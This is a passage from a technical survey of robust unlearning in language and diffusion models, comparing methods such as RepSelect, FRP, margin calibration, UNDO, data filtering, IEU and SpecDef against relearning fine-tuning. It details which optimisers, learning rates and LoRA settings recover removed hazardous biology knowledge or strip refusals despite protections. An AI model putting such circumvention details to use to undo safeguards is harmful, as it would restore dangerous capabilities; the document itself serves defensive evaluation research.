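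The researchers give two reasons for this. Changing the strongest directions damages the model, because they also carry much of the activity on ordinary text. Much of the weight change during relearning also occurs in these directions. In a simulated 50-step attack, 34% of the weight change within the components they analysed fell in the 50 strongest directions. The same share was 33–41% for the changes made by ordinary unlearning methods and about 6% for those made by RepSelect. Most of the attack's change fell outside the top 50, so RepSelect reduces the overlap without eliminating it.

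Sondej and colleagues tested three models, the largest with 15.7 billion parameters, on five forget sets. After ten passes of relearning on separate examples, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times as large as the best baseline's. On Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP's biology material, the average probability per token was 0.017 before relearning and peaked at 0.033 during it. An attacker who knew how the filter worked and applied it to the relearning updates reached a probability of only 0.023.

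The ratios overstate how well RepSelect works in some cases. All methods had to stop unlearning once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text drifted past a small limit, and by then NPO and RMU had removed so little of the biology material that even a modest reduction can be many times larger than theirs. On text about animal abuse, RepSelect's reduction after relearning was only 13%. The researchers calculate that this leaves about 0.1% of the original probability over a 50-token answer, since $0.87^{50}\approx0.001$. But that is the probability of one exact wording, and a model can express the same harmful idea in many other ways.

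RepSelect's check across LoRA settings also concerns unlearning, not the later attack. The researchers varied the adapter from step 1, using ranks of 2, 8 and 32, a learning rate three times lower, and two or four passes over the data. The 50 strongest gradient directions overlapped by 77–92% with those from the default setting. A learning rate three times higher made the adapter's training diverge. The filter therefore doesn't need careful tuning of the adapter, but the check gives no evidence about later fine-tuning with different ranks, learning rates or durations.

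A run takes 5 to 20 minutes on one GPU. Longer unlearning with several updates lowered the answer probability further before relearning but protected less against relearning. A developer who tested the model only before relearning would have chosen the less robust version.

### Choosing which weights to remove

Earlier research suggested that unlearning lasts longer if it moves the weights further from the original model. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, object that random noise also moves the weights a long way. They instead measure whether the change falls on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

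Each weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies the activation of one input channel $j$. Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical size of that activation on forget and retain data. The two importance scores are

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f},$$

with a small constant in each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If $D$ contains the squared change of every weight, the forget–retain alignment gap (FRAG) is

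$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

A high value means unlearning changed forget-critical weights and spared retain-critical ones. Computing it requires a few passes of data through the model but no relearning attack.

This might predict robustness because the gradient for $W_{ij}$ contains the activation $x_j$ as a factor. To first order, fine-tuning therefore can't move the weights attached to a channel that is inactive on the user's data, so any unlearning there survives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument weakens when the attacker has forget data, because those data activate the channels again.

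The choice of optimiser can also weaken this argument. If a channel's activation is 0.01 on the user's data and 1 on the forget data, plain SGD on the user's data moves its weights about a hundred times less than forget data would, other things being equal. Adam rescales gradients, so it may move them about as far as forget data would. Only weights with a gradient of exactly zero stay fixed under both optimisers, apart from any weight decay. The optimiser is therefore an especially relevant setting to vary when testing the argument. Fine-tuning can also restore the lost behaviour by changing other weights, which a first-order argument about individual weights ignores.

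FRAG still predicted relearning better than distance did. Across 30 unlearned models, its rank correlation with the amount relearned was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. FRAG mainly separates pruning from ordinary unlearning, because methods that change all the weights slightly receive almost identical scores.

Forget–Retain Pruning (FRP) uses the same importance scores for unlearning. It ranks the weights in each row of a weight matrix by $F$, by $R$ and by magnitude. It then scores each weight by adding its $F$ rank to a multiple of its magnitude rank and subtracting $\beta$ times its $R$ rank, and sets the highest-scoring weights to zero.

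The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, averaged over three sizes of forget set. Extraction strength measures how much of a forgotten answer the model can reproduce word for word when given the beginning, and lower is better. The first row shows a model that never trained on the forget set. Selective pruning is an earlier method that removes whole neurons.

| Model | Utility | Before fine-tuning | After retain data | After forget data | After both |
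|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| RMU | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| NPO | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| Selective pruning | 0.486 | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.200 | 0.237 |
| FRP, $\beta=0.15$ | 0.494 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.201 |
| FRP, $\beta=0$ | 0.384 | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 |

FRP with $\beta=0$ stayed closest to the never-trained model but had about a third less utility. With $\beta=0.15$, it matched the utility of NPO and selective pruning and still relearned less than either. On a much larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, FRP lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58% to 43%, and fine-tuning on retain data did not raise it again. However, 43% is well above guessing, and MMLU accuracy fell from 79% to 67%.

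### Lowering the answer's margin

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, trace fragility to the unlearning loss. For each token of a forgotten answer, they define the margin as

$$m=\log p(\text{correct token})-\log p(\text{most likely other token}).$$

One paper compared models unlearned with 14 methods, in three sizes of Llama, with reference models trained without the forget set. It measured each model's margin, which is positive when the model would still choose the correct token. In 41 of the 42 cases, the unlearned model's average margin at each answer's most uncertain position was higher than the reference's. The paper calls this gap the margin cliff.

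Losses such as NPO's can cause the shortfall because their gradient fades once the correct token becomes improbable, while the retain loss keeps pulling the other way. Margin calibration adds a loss that keeps pushing until the margin reaches the reference's value $m_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\frac1\kappa\log\!\left(1+e^{\kappa(m-m_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

Its derivative with respect to the margin depends only on the gap $m-m_{\text{ref}}$. With $\kappa=5$, the derivative is 0.99995 for a token whose margin is 2 above the reference, however improbable the token already is. It falls to 0.5 at the reference and to 0.007 at 1 below it. The method trains a LoRA adapter for 80 steps on an already unlearned model, keeps the original unlearning loss, and adds a penalty for changing the model's answers to unrelated instructions.

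Yin and colleagues also prove a bound on later fine-tuning. Let $d_N$ be the average margin after $N$ steps, minus the reference's. If no step is longer than $s$, then

$$d_N\le d_0+NsG+\tfrac12Ns^2L+c.$$

Here $G$ and $L$ are the margin's largest slope and curvature constant in the region the attack can reach, and $c$ is a small approximation error. The bound holds for both LoRA and full-parameter training, with any optimiser, if the step length and number of steps are limited and the weights stay within a bounded region.

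Those limits describe much of what a developer doesn't know about the later configuration. Margin calibration ended with an average $d_0$ of −30.8 on a 1B model. If each step could raise the margin by at most 0.1, 300 steps could not bring it back to the reference level. With steps ten times as long, the same guarantee would cover only about 30 steps, or fewer if curvature matters. The bound applies to any starting model; margin calibration lowers the starting value but doesn't make the margin harder to raise. The bound was also ten to a hundred times larger than the measured changes, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

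Those experiments varied the attack more than most. With LoRA fine-tuning on 20 forgotten examples, the average overlap between the model's answers and the true ones, on other forgotten questions, fell from 0.41 without margin calibration to 0.18 with it. No version exceeded 0.33 with up to 100 examples. The method also lowered the overlap after three stronger attacks:

- by 0.15 with LoRA of rank 32 instead of 8
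- by 0.19 with 100 trained input vectors and all the weights fixed
- by 0.26 with full-parameter fine-tuning on 50 examples

Average utility on TOFU fell sharply, from 0.27 to 0.11, and the RMU version, which had one of the lowest overlaps after the attack, ended with a utility of zero. TOFU's utility score is a harmonic mean, so one very poor component can pull it down. MMLU accuracy in the 3B and 8B models also stayed within 0.03 of the starting value for 11 of the 14 methods. Even so, some of the robustness probably comes from general damage to the models.

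The main version of the method also requires a reference model trained without the forget set, but a developer who had such a model could release it instead. Yin and colleagues therefore tested a variant that takes its target margins from the original model. In this variant, the margin loss on the forget set is mostly inactive, yet the variant was almost as robust, with an overlap only 0.02 higher, and had even lower utility. This makes it doubtful that the margin loss explains the gain. The unlearning loss, which stays active, or damage from the extra training might explain more of it.

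### Distilling the unlearned model

It is hard to prove that editing an existing network has removed the knowledge. Distillation partly avoids this problem by training a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an unlearned model, the teacher. If knowledge remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't appear in its outputs, the student has little opportunity to learn it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, propose a version called UNDO that can stop short of a completely fresh student. It first applies an ordinary unlearning method to obtain weights $\theta_u$, then damages a copy of them:

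$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u+\alpha\beta N.$$

$N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Finally, the student trains to match the unlearned model's outputs. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the hidden knowledge but also more of the useful kind, so the student needs more training to recover.

In experiments on removing a language or certain kinds of arithmetic from small models, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute of retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. It also improved robustness on WMDP, a more realistic test. The saving matters less for large models, because even 60% of a pretraining run takes far more compute than gradient filtering, which runs in minutes. Sondej and colleagues estimate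 that distilling into a fresh model takes about as much compute as pretraining, and regard it as suited to a different situation.

The choice of teacher may also matter. If a teacher gives the correct answer an unusually low probability, that low probability still identifies the answer, and a student that copies the teacher's full output probabilities could learn this pattern. A teacher whose outputs resemble those of a model that never learned the answer would be safer to copy. Margin calibration produces very low margins, so it might be a poor first step for distillation, although this is only a conjecture.

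### Filtering the data before pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the data before training. Their filter runs a quick search for suspicious terms, then uses a classifier to examine the flagged documents. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, but a developer who has already trained a model would have to repeat the entire run.

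The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biothreat text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training methods in the comparison withstood. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The attacks on the editing methods were far shorter. TAR's main tests, for example, lasted 500 steps, although attacks can't be compared by step count alone.

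Filtering the training data leaves no suppressed circuit for later fine-tuning to revive, which is a good reason to expect some resistance to relearning under any configuration. The protection depends on the filter, because the model still learns from documents that the filter misses and can infer facts from related material. Filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. If a problem arises after training, such as a demand to delete someone's data, a company can't use filtering without retraining the model.

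### The never-trained model as a yardstick

The natural standard for unlearning is a model that never had the knowledge. A fine-tuning attack can teach that model the material too, so the test is whether an unlearned model learns it faster.

Let $T_u(q)$ be the number of steps that an unlearned model needs to reach a score $q$ on the forgotten material, and $T_0(q)$ the number that a never-trained model needs under the same configuration. The relative relearning time is

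$$\rho(q)=\frac{T_u(q)}{T_0(q)}.$$

If the never-trained model needs 1,000 steps and the unlearned one needs 100, the ratio is 0.1, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the unlearned model. A ratio near 1 means that an attacker gains little or nothing by starting from the unlearned model instead of the never-trained one.

A ratio above 1 is harder to interpret, because the unlearned model might contain a trap of the kind that Meta-Unlearning sets, or it might be too damaged to learn normally. In the TOFU results, FRP with $\beta=0$ had an extraction strength of 0.071 after training on forget data, lower than the never-trained model's 0.081. Its utility was also much lower, so general damage may explain the result. A control task, such as teaching both models an unrelated set of facts, would help to identify such damage.

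The choice of $q$ also matters. Margin calibration pushes the correct answer far below its level in a never-trained model, and an attacker has to undo that before any knowledge becomes visible. The calibrated model could therefore look slow to relearn at a low threshold but later overtake the never-trained one. Comparing full learning curves, rather than single scores after a fixed number of steps, would reveal this.

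Comparing an unlearned model with one that never saw the forgotten facts is simpler when the test uses some of those facts for training and others for questions. If the facts are independent, the model that never saw them can't learn the held-out ones, however long it trains. Any score above that model's must then come from knowledge that survived unlearning. The relearning test for MCU follows this design. With MCU's best version, the cybersecurity score rose from 25.9% to 31.6%, which suggests that some knowledge remained, unless the training facts gave clues to the others.

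The never-trained model must also be tested under the same range of configurations as the unlearned one. A learning rate that works well for one may be too low or too high for the other, so a comparison at a single rate could make either look more robust. Finding the best rate for each model separately gives a fairer estimate of how much an attacker gains by starting from the unlearned model.

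## Making later fine-tuning slow

Knowledge that survives unlearning does less harm if it takes a very long time to recover. Some methods try to increase the number of fine-tuning steps needed to recover it, usually by making the loss surface more sharply curved, whereas SAM flattens it. These methods don't simulate later fine-tuning, but most rely on assumptions about the optimiser.

### Why high curvature slows training

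Let $L$ be an upper limit on the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, $\theta_0$ the starting weights, and $\theta_*$ a solution, meaning weights at which the gradient is zero. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* gives the standard bound for gradient descent. With a learning rate of $1/L$, the gradient's length falls to $\epsilon$ or below within

$$k=\frac{L^2\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

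steps. Doubling either the curvature or the distance to the solution quadruples this number. Nesterov's method, which adds momentum, has a better bound for convex losses, but the number of steps still grows with the distance and with $\sqrt{L}$.

High curvature forces small learning rates because a gradient gives the slope only at the current weights. On a sharply curved surface, the slope changes quickly, so a long step carries the weights past the minimum and up the other side. Gradient descent oscillates at learning rates above $1/L$ and can diverge above $2/L$.

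Small steps slow recovery only if fine-tuning has to move the weights along a flatter direction. Suppose the loss has curvature $h$ along one direction and 1 along another, and the forgotten knowledge returns along the second. At a learning rate of $1/h$, each step covers $1/h$ of the remaining distance along that second direction.

| Curvature $h$ of the steep direction | Steps to cover 90% of the flat direction |
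|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 230 |
| 10,000 | 23,025 |

If recovering the knowledge meant moving the weights along the steep direction instead, one step would be enough at any value of $h$. The speed of recovery depends on the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, and on the direction in which the weights have to move.

The bound for gradient descent can't rule out such a fast recovery, because it shows that $k$ steps are enough but doesn't show that fewer would fail. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to earlier defences that raise the condition number. They derive lower bounds on the loss that remains after a given number of steps, and these guarantee slow training only if the gradients on harmful data are also small. Their proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum,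 which large networks don't have.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, BECON, penalises any drop in the loss on harmful data after one small gradient step, and also raises an estimate of the condition number. These two goals partly conflict. BECON estimates the largest curvature from the size of a gradient on harmful data, so it raises the estimate by making that gradient larger, and a larger gradient tends to make the loss drop more in one step. Nguyen and colleagues still report that the model resists relearning better and remains largely trainable on other tasks.

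A developer could also try to increase the distance to the solution. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* argues that this is unpromising because a pre-trained model usually starts close to a solution for any new task, and gradient-ascent methods designed to increase the distance have not worked.

### Relearning convergence delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, turn the speed of relearning into a score. Let $E_t$ be the model's error on the forget set after $t$ steps of relearning, and $E_*$ the error of a model fully trained on that set. The relearning convergence delay is

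$$\int_0^\infty (E_t-E_*)\,dt,$$

the area between the relearning curve and its final level. In practice, they add up the error over a fixed number of steps or epochs. A model that looks unlearned but recovers within a few steps gets a low score, even if its initial error is high.

For gradient descent on a convex loss, they prove that the delay is at most the condition number on the forget set multiplied by the initial excess loss. Their method, Influence Eliminating Unlearning (IEU), tries to raise both factors with the update

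$$\theta_{t+1}=\alpha\theta_t+(1-\alpha)\,\xi_t-\eta\nabla L_r(\theta_t)+c\,\eta\nabla L_f(\theta_t).$$

$L_r$ and $L_f$ are the ordinary prediction losses on the retain and forget sets, so the last term is gradient ascent on forget data, and $c$ sets its strength. The vector $\xi_t$ contains fresh random weights like those of an untrained network. Tran and Woo reason that the condition number is high in an untrained network and falls during training, so moving the weights back towards random values should raise it.

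IEU never computes the delay or the condition number during unlearning, so it maximises the delay only indirectly. Raising an upper limit on the delay need not raise the delay itself. The argument about random weights is also doubtful. Most experiments use $\alpha=0.9999$ or higher, which averages so many independent draws that the remaining noise has less than 1% of the spread of real starting weights. The mixing step therefore mostly shrinks the weights towards zero.

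When relearning used plain gradient steps, IEU delayed it for a long time and kept the model's behaviour close to that of one retrained without the forget set. Tran and Woo applied IEU to image classifiers, then trained the classifiers on the forget set for 100 epochs with SGD. On TinyImageNet, with half the training images forgotten at random, IEU with noise differed from the retrained model by an average of 0.026 across three accuracy scores and a privacy test, compared with 0.066 to 0.118 for four other methods. The methods' ranking by delay stayed much the same at learning rates of $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, although at the lowest rate the scores were nearly indistinguishable when whole classes had been forgotten.

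The advantage disappeared on Stable Diffusion. Tran and Woo state that this model can't be trained with gradient descent alone, so they used Adam to make it relearn sexual content. They added IEU's two components to ESD and to SalUn, which changes only the weights with the largest gradients on forget data. The nudity score is the share of generated images in which a detector finds nudity.

| Method | Nudity score before relearning | Delay with Adam |
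|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.413 | 538.0 |
| ESD + noise | 0.224 | 524.1 |
| ESD + ascent and noise | 0.330 | 517.2 |
| SalUn | 0.500 | 530.4 |
| SalUn + noise | 0.272 | 525.4 |
| SalUn + ascent and noise | 0.250 | 506.5 |

IEU made the models safer before relearning, but the delay in relearning was up to 4.5% shorter than without it. Tran and Woo describe this as faster relearning in the main text, but in the appendix they call the delays comparable. "Comparable" is better supported, because the differences are small and the table gives one value per method with no margin of error. Tran and Woo acknowledge that IEU is less effective when relearning uses Adam.

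This is the clearest case so far of robustness that fails to carry over from one optimiser to another. However, the model, task and error measure changed along with the optimiser, so the failure can't be attributed to the optimiser alone. Relearning the image classifiers with Adam would separate these effects, and should be easy because some of those classifiers were originally trained with Adam.

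### How Adam cancels the delay

Adam's scaling is a good reason to expect this failure. In the example with curvatures $h$ and 1, suppose each direction is a single weight and both weights have to move by 1. Gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/h$ moves the first weight to its target in one step but hardly moves the second.

The first weight's gradient is $h$ times as large, but Adam divides it by a running estimate that is also $h$ times as large, so both weights follow the same path. At a learning rate of 0.01, Adam covers 90% of the distance in 100 to 200 steps, whether $h$ is 1 or 10,000. A defence that works by raising the condition number doesn't slow Adam in this example.

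Adam rescales individual weights, so it can't always do this. If the steep direction combines many weights, dividing each weight's gradient by that gradient's size doesn't separate the steep direction from the flat ones. Adam also limits how far each weight moves, but not how strongly that movement affects the model's output.

### How SpecDef changes the weights

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, is the method that *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* proposes. It uses the singular value decomposition $W=U\Sigma V^\top$ of a weight matrix, in which the singular values in $\Sigma$ measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest of them by a number $\alpha$ and adds a layer that compensates:

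$$W=\big(U\,T^{-1}U^\top\big)\big(U\,T\,\Sigma\,V^\top\big).$$

The diagonal matrix $T$ contains $\alpha$ for each selected singular value and 1 for the rest. The right-hand factor replaces the original matrix, and the left-hand factor is the compensating layer. Together they give the same output as the original matrix, apart from rounding errors.

However, the curvature changes a great deal. The researchers prove a lower bound on the Hessian's largest singular value that is proportional to the weight matrix's enlarged singular value. The bound is weak if the enlarged directions align poorly with those of the neighbouring layers, so SpecDef enlarges 25 singular values in each selected matrix by default.

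SpecDef can defeat Adam even though Adam normalises the gradient. Suppose SpecDef replaces a weight of 1 with the product $0.0001\times10{,}000$. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, Adam's first step changes each number by about $10^{-5}$. For the original weight, this would have changed the output by 0.001%. After the replacement, the same step can raise the small factor from 0.0001 to 0.00011, which the large factor magnifies into a 10% change in the output.

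Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter language model takes less than 15 seconds. Scores on standard benchmarks changed by no more than one point, even with a multiplier of one billion.

### Results across learning rates

The main relearning test used a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which ELM, another unlearning method, had removed knowledge of hazardous biology. The researchers applied SpecDef to five randomly chosen layers, then fine-tuned all the weights on 1,020 WMDP questions with AdamW. Each run ended after 510 steps, or earlier if accuracy on other WMDP questions passed 60% or the model's perplexity doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and the researchers treated a doubling as collapse.

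The table gives the average number of steps and final accuracy over three runs. The model's accuracy before relearning was 20%.

| Learning rate | No SpecDef | $\alpha=1{,}000$ | $\alpha=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 120 steps, 62% | 176 steps, 42%, at least one run collapsed | 13 steps, 20%, all collapsed |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 33 steps, 64% | 26 steps, 28%, all collapsed | 10 steps, 22%, all collapsed |
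| $10^{-5}$ | 26 steps, 66% | 16 steps, 24%, all collapsed | 10 steps, 22%, all collapsed |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 33 steps, 65% | 10 steps, 22%, all collapsed | 10 steps, 19%, all collapsed |

With a multiplier of 2,500 or more, all runs collapsed at every learning rate tested, even though SpecDef had not been trained on any of these configurations. This is strong evidence that SpecDef stops ordinary relearning within that range.

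In the results, though, the models break almost at once rather than relearning slowly. Each run stopped when perplexity doubled, so the test can't show whether further training would have repaired them.

The sweep also left out learning rates below $10^{-6}$, at which ordinary models had failed to reach the target within 510 steps. SpecDef changes which rates are useful because it enlarges some gradients and magnifies the effect of some steps. A range chosen for ordinary models may therefore miss the rates that matter most for a protected model.

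### Other optimisers and LoRA

The researchers also tried three optimisers that account for curvature or the structure of weight matrices. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each weight and take shorter steps where it is high. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes its update about equally strong in all directions, which might help against a few enlarged singular values.

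The next table gives the smallest tested multiplier at which every run collapsed at every learning rate. The researchers didn't test the same multipliers or learning rates in each case, so the values are only a rough guide.

| Fine-tuning | Aim of the fine-tuning | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | Relearn biology | 1,000 |
| AdamW | Relearn biology | 2,500 |
| AdaHessian | Relearn biology | 10,000 |
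| Muon | Relearn biology | 100,000 |
| AdamW with LoRA, GPT-OSS-20B | Remove refusals | 10,000 |
| AdamW, Llama-3.1-8B | Remove refusals | 1,000,000 |

SpecDef blocked relearning with all of these optimisers once the multiplier was high enough, but the required multiplier varied a lot. A developer who had tested only AdamW might have chosen 2,500, which would probably have failed against Muon. With Muon and a multiplier of 1,000, no run collapsed at any of the three learning rates, and at $10^{-5}$ relearning reached 53% accuracy, compared with 29% without SpecDef.

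A multiplier that is too small can therefore be worse than none, because larger gradients speed up training until the steps become unstable. The same happened when the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with AdamW to give harmful answers. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the unprotected model reached the target after 293 steps. With a multiplier of 1,000, the runs ended after an average of 33 steps. At least one run collapsed, but at least one reached the target without collapsing.

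Large multipliers hardly affect a model's normal outputs, so developers can choose one far above any in the table. This gives SpecDef an advantage over methods such as ResAlign, which may need another simulation to cover a new kind of fine-tuning. Developers still can't tell from the tests how large a multiplier they need for an optimiser that nobody has tried.

The LoRA experiment used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, and tested whether fine-tuning could remove its refusals of harmful requests, not whether it could restore unlearned knowledge. Without SpecDef, LoRA of rank 8 raised the share of harmful answers above 60% in 193 to 580 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef, a multiplier of 1,000 protected the model unreliably at the two lower learning rates, and a multiplier of 10,000 made every run collapse by the first check, after 10 steps. This suggests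 that SpecDef can work on larger models and against LoRA, but the experiment tested only one rank and three learning rates, a small part of the range that users might choose.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, LoRA restored Van Gogh's style within 10 epochs after ESD had erased it, even with IMMA's protection. When SpecDef was applied to all 48 cross-attention matrices with a multiplier of 10,000, LoRA did not restore the style in 50 epochs. In a similar test on nudity, the detector found no images containing nudity. Altering only five of the 48 matrices gave much weaker protection, and the detector found nudity in an average of 83 images, compared with 119 for the unprotected model.

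### When collapse counts as success

The researchers count a collapsed model as a successful defence, because an attacker wants a working model. By this standard, SpecDef succeeded in the style experiment, where the protected model ended up producing only black images.

SpecDef raises curvature for every kind of training data, and the researchers acknowledge that it prevents training on any of it. A benign user who fine-tunes a protected model on school mathematics at an ordinary learning rate can expect the model to break too, instead of getting better at mathematics. The forgotten knowledge may still stay hidden.

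SpecDef suits a model that people are meant to run but not adapt. ResAlign and ILU meet the harder requirement of keeping a model adaptable, since their models learned new tasks about as well as unprotected ones. SpecDef's researchers suggest that later versions could link the enlarged singular values to particular kinds of data, so that only harmful training becomes difficult. Nguyen and colleagues pursue a similar aim with BECON by measuring gradients and curvature on harmful data, so its protection may depend on which data the developer chooses.

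### Accidents and determined adversaries

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* distinguishes two situations. In the "safety regime", nobody is trying to defeat the protection, and the aim is to prevent accidents. A user might accidentally remove a safeguard, or training with rewards might push a model towards unsafe behaviour that scores well. In the "security regime", someone wants the hazardous ability and can change the weights, the training method and the model itself.

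Slowing or breaking ordinary fine-tuning can be enough in the safety regime. A user who sees a model collapse after ten steps will probably give up or choose another model, and has no reason to study how the protection works. The optimiser still matters, because a user may happen to pick one that the developer never tested.

The researchers prove that, in the security regime, an informed adversary can restore fast training with an overhead that grows linearly with model size. This holds for SpecDef and a broad class of other methods that control the speed of convergence. Such defences may deter people with little skill or computing power, but they can't guarantee protection against a well-resourced group such as a state weapons programme.

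Unlearning has to withstand both benign fine-tuning, which belongs to the safety regime, and deliberate relearning, which belongs to the security regime if the attacker is prepared to study the defence. Benign users also need their training to succeed, and SpecDef prevents that. SpecDef's results with standard optimisers are therefore evidence about accidents and unsophisticated attacks, even though the relearning test used hazardous biology data.

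## How to test robustness to configurations not used in training

A defence that works against one optimiser can fail against another, as SpecDef can when its multiplier is too small. No test can cover every configuration, so what a test can show depends largely on which runs the tester chooses and how the tester combines their results.

### Choosing what to hold out

A held-out set chosen at random from all combinations of settings is the easiest to build, but it makes a weak test. ResAlign's pool has up to 96 combinations of learning rate, number of steps, loss, optimiser and trainable parameters. Each combination has eight neighbours that differ from it in one setting. If the developer sets aside 24 combinations at random, about six of each held-out combination's eight neighbours stay in training on average. A good result then shows only that the model is robust to new combinations of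 familiar settings.

To measure a model's robustness to an unfamiliar optimiser, the developer has to remove from training every combination that includes it, repeat the unlearning, and then test with that optimiser. The same goes for tuning methods and datasets. This is practical for ResAlign, which takes about an hour to train, but much less so for TAR, which took about five days in one comparison. The ResAlign versions that simulated only LoRA or only full-parameter fine-tuning are good examples of this design.

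Tests should also separate learning rates and numbers of steps inside the training range from those outside it, because an average over both could hide a failure outside the range. A configuration can also be new because it combines settings that appeared in training only separately. ResAlign's training left out some combinations of a high learning rate and many steps, so a run with one of these combinations could move the weights further than any run simulated in training.

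Changing one setting at a time shows which setting causes a failure, but the effect of one often depends on another. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model on forget and retain data from TOFU at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. One epoch with AdamW raised the model's extraction strength, a measure of word-for-word recall, from 0.035 to 0.134, while Adagrad raised it to 0.597. Testing only at that learning rate would understate the risk from AdamW, which reached 0.611 at $2\times10^{-5}$.

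Testing every combination soon becomes too slow. With five settings and four options for each, changing one at a time takes 16 runs, while the full grid takes 1,024. Chen and colleagues say their shortest relearning attack takes about half an hour on a model with a billion parameters. At that speed, with three seeds per run, the small design would take about a day and the full grid about 64 days. Random sampling is a reasonable compromise, since 59 random combinations have a 95% chance of including at least one from any given group that makes up 5% of the grid. An attacker would also try combinations close to those that had already worked, and a thorough test should do the same.

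### Repeating runs and deciding when to stop

Unlearning and the later fine-tuning both involve chance, so both need repeating. Results can vary widely between unlearning runs. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, fine-tuning on retain data alone raised one RMU model's extraction strength from 0.056 to 0.291 and another's only from 0.035 to 0.039. They used a single seed throughout, so it is unclear how many of the smaller differences they found would recur with other seeds.

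Pairing runs by seed gives more information when there are few seeds. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) introduces a loss called CLReg that pushes a model's representations of forget text away from those of retain text. The paper compares SimNPO, a variant of NPO without a reference model, with and without CLReg on three seeds. CLReg reduced recovery on all three, by an average of 0.101 on a scale explained below. If the paper's figure of 0.032 is the standard deviation of the three differences, the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18, which makes it fairly certain that CLReg reduces recovery but leaves the size of the reduction uncertain.

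Repeats matter even more for the worst result in a large set, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 configurations all have a true score of 0.30 and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 20 measured scores will average about 0.36. Rerunning the worst configuration with fresh seeds removes this bias.

A flat stretch in the recovery curve doesn't always mean that recovery has finished. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, TAR held for about 500 steps before its results began to vary. Once the curve levels off, it is safer to continue the run well past the longest flat stretch seen in any earlier run, and to state the compute limit if the curve is still flat at the end.

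### Checking that each run can restore the knowledge

Some fine-tuning runs are too weak to restore the unlearned knowledge, and others ruin the model before it relearns. Either kind can make a defence look strong. The tester should therefore first try each run on a model unlearned with an ordinary method, to see whether the knowledge returns, and on the original model, to see whether general ability survives.

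Chen and colleagues apply a version of this check, discarding any setting in which no method's extraction strength rises by at least 0.10, since a run that recovers nothing under any method can't be used to compare their robustness. The table gives extraction strength after one epoch with five optimisers, all at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. FRP is Chen and colleagues' pruning method.

| Optimiser | Never trained on the forget set | RMU | NPO | FRP |
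|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| AdamW | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| SGD | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.076 |
| Adafactor | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.079 |
| Adagrad | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that three of the five settings are not real attacks. Both forms of SGD recovered almost nothing. Adafactor damaged every model, and even the one that never trained on the forget set lost half its utility. AdamW raised RMU's score by 0.099 at this learning rate, just short of the cut-off, so only Adagrad remains.

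Counting all five settings would make RMU look much more robust than it is. Its extraction strength averages 0.178 over the five but reaches 0.597 with Adagrad. A developer could also claim that RMU resisted four of the five optimisers.

SGD usually needs a much higher learning rate than AdamW, so the SGD results don't show that SGD is harmless. The tester should use a separate range of learning rates for each optimiser, and can find these ranges on the model unlearned with the ordinary method.

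Across all their sweeps, Chen and colleagues count eight settings as effective under their cut-off, and FRP ended with a lower extraction strength than RMU and NPO in all eight. This is much weaker evidence than eight independent confirmations, because seven of the settings use AdamW on the same forget and retain data, with a different learning rate or more epochs. The eighth uses Adagrad. The sweeps also didn't vary which parameters the attacker trains.

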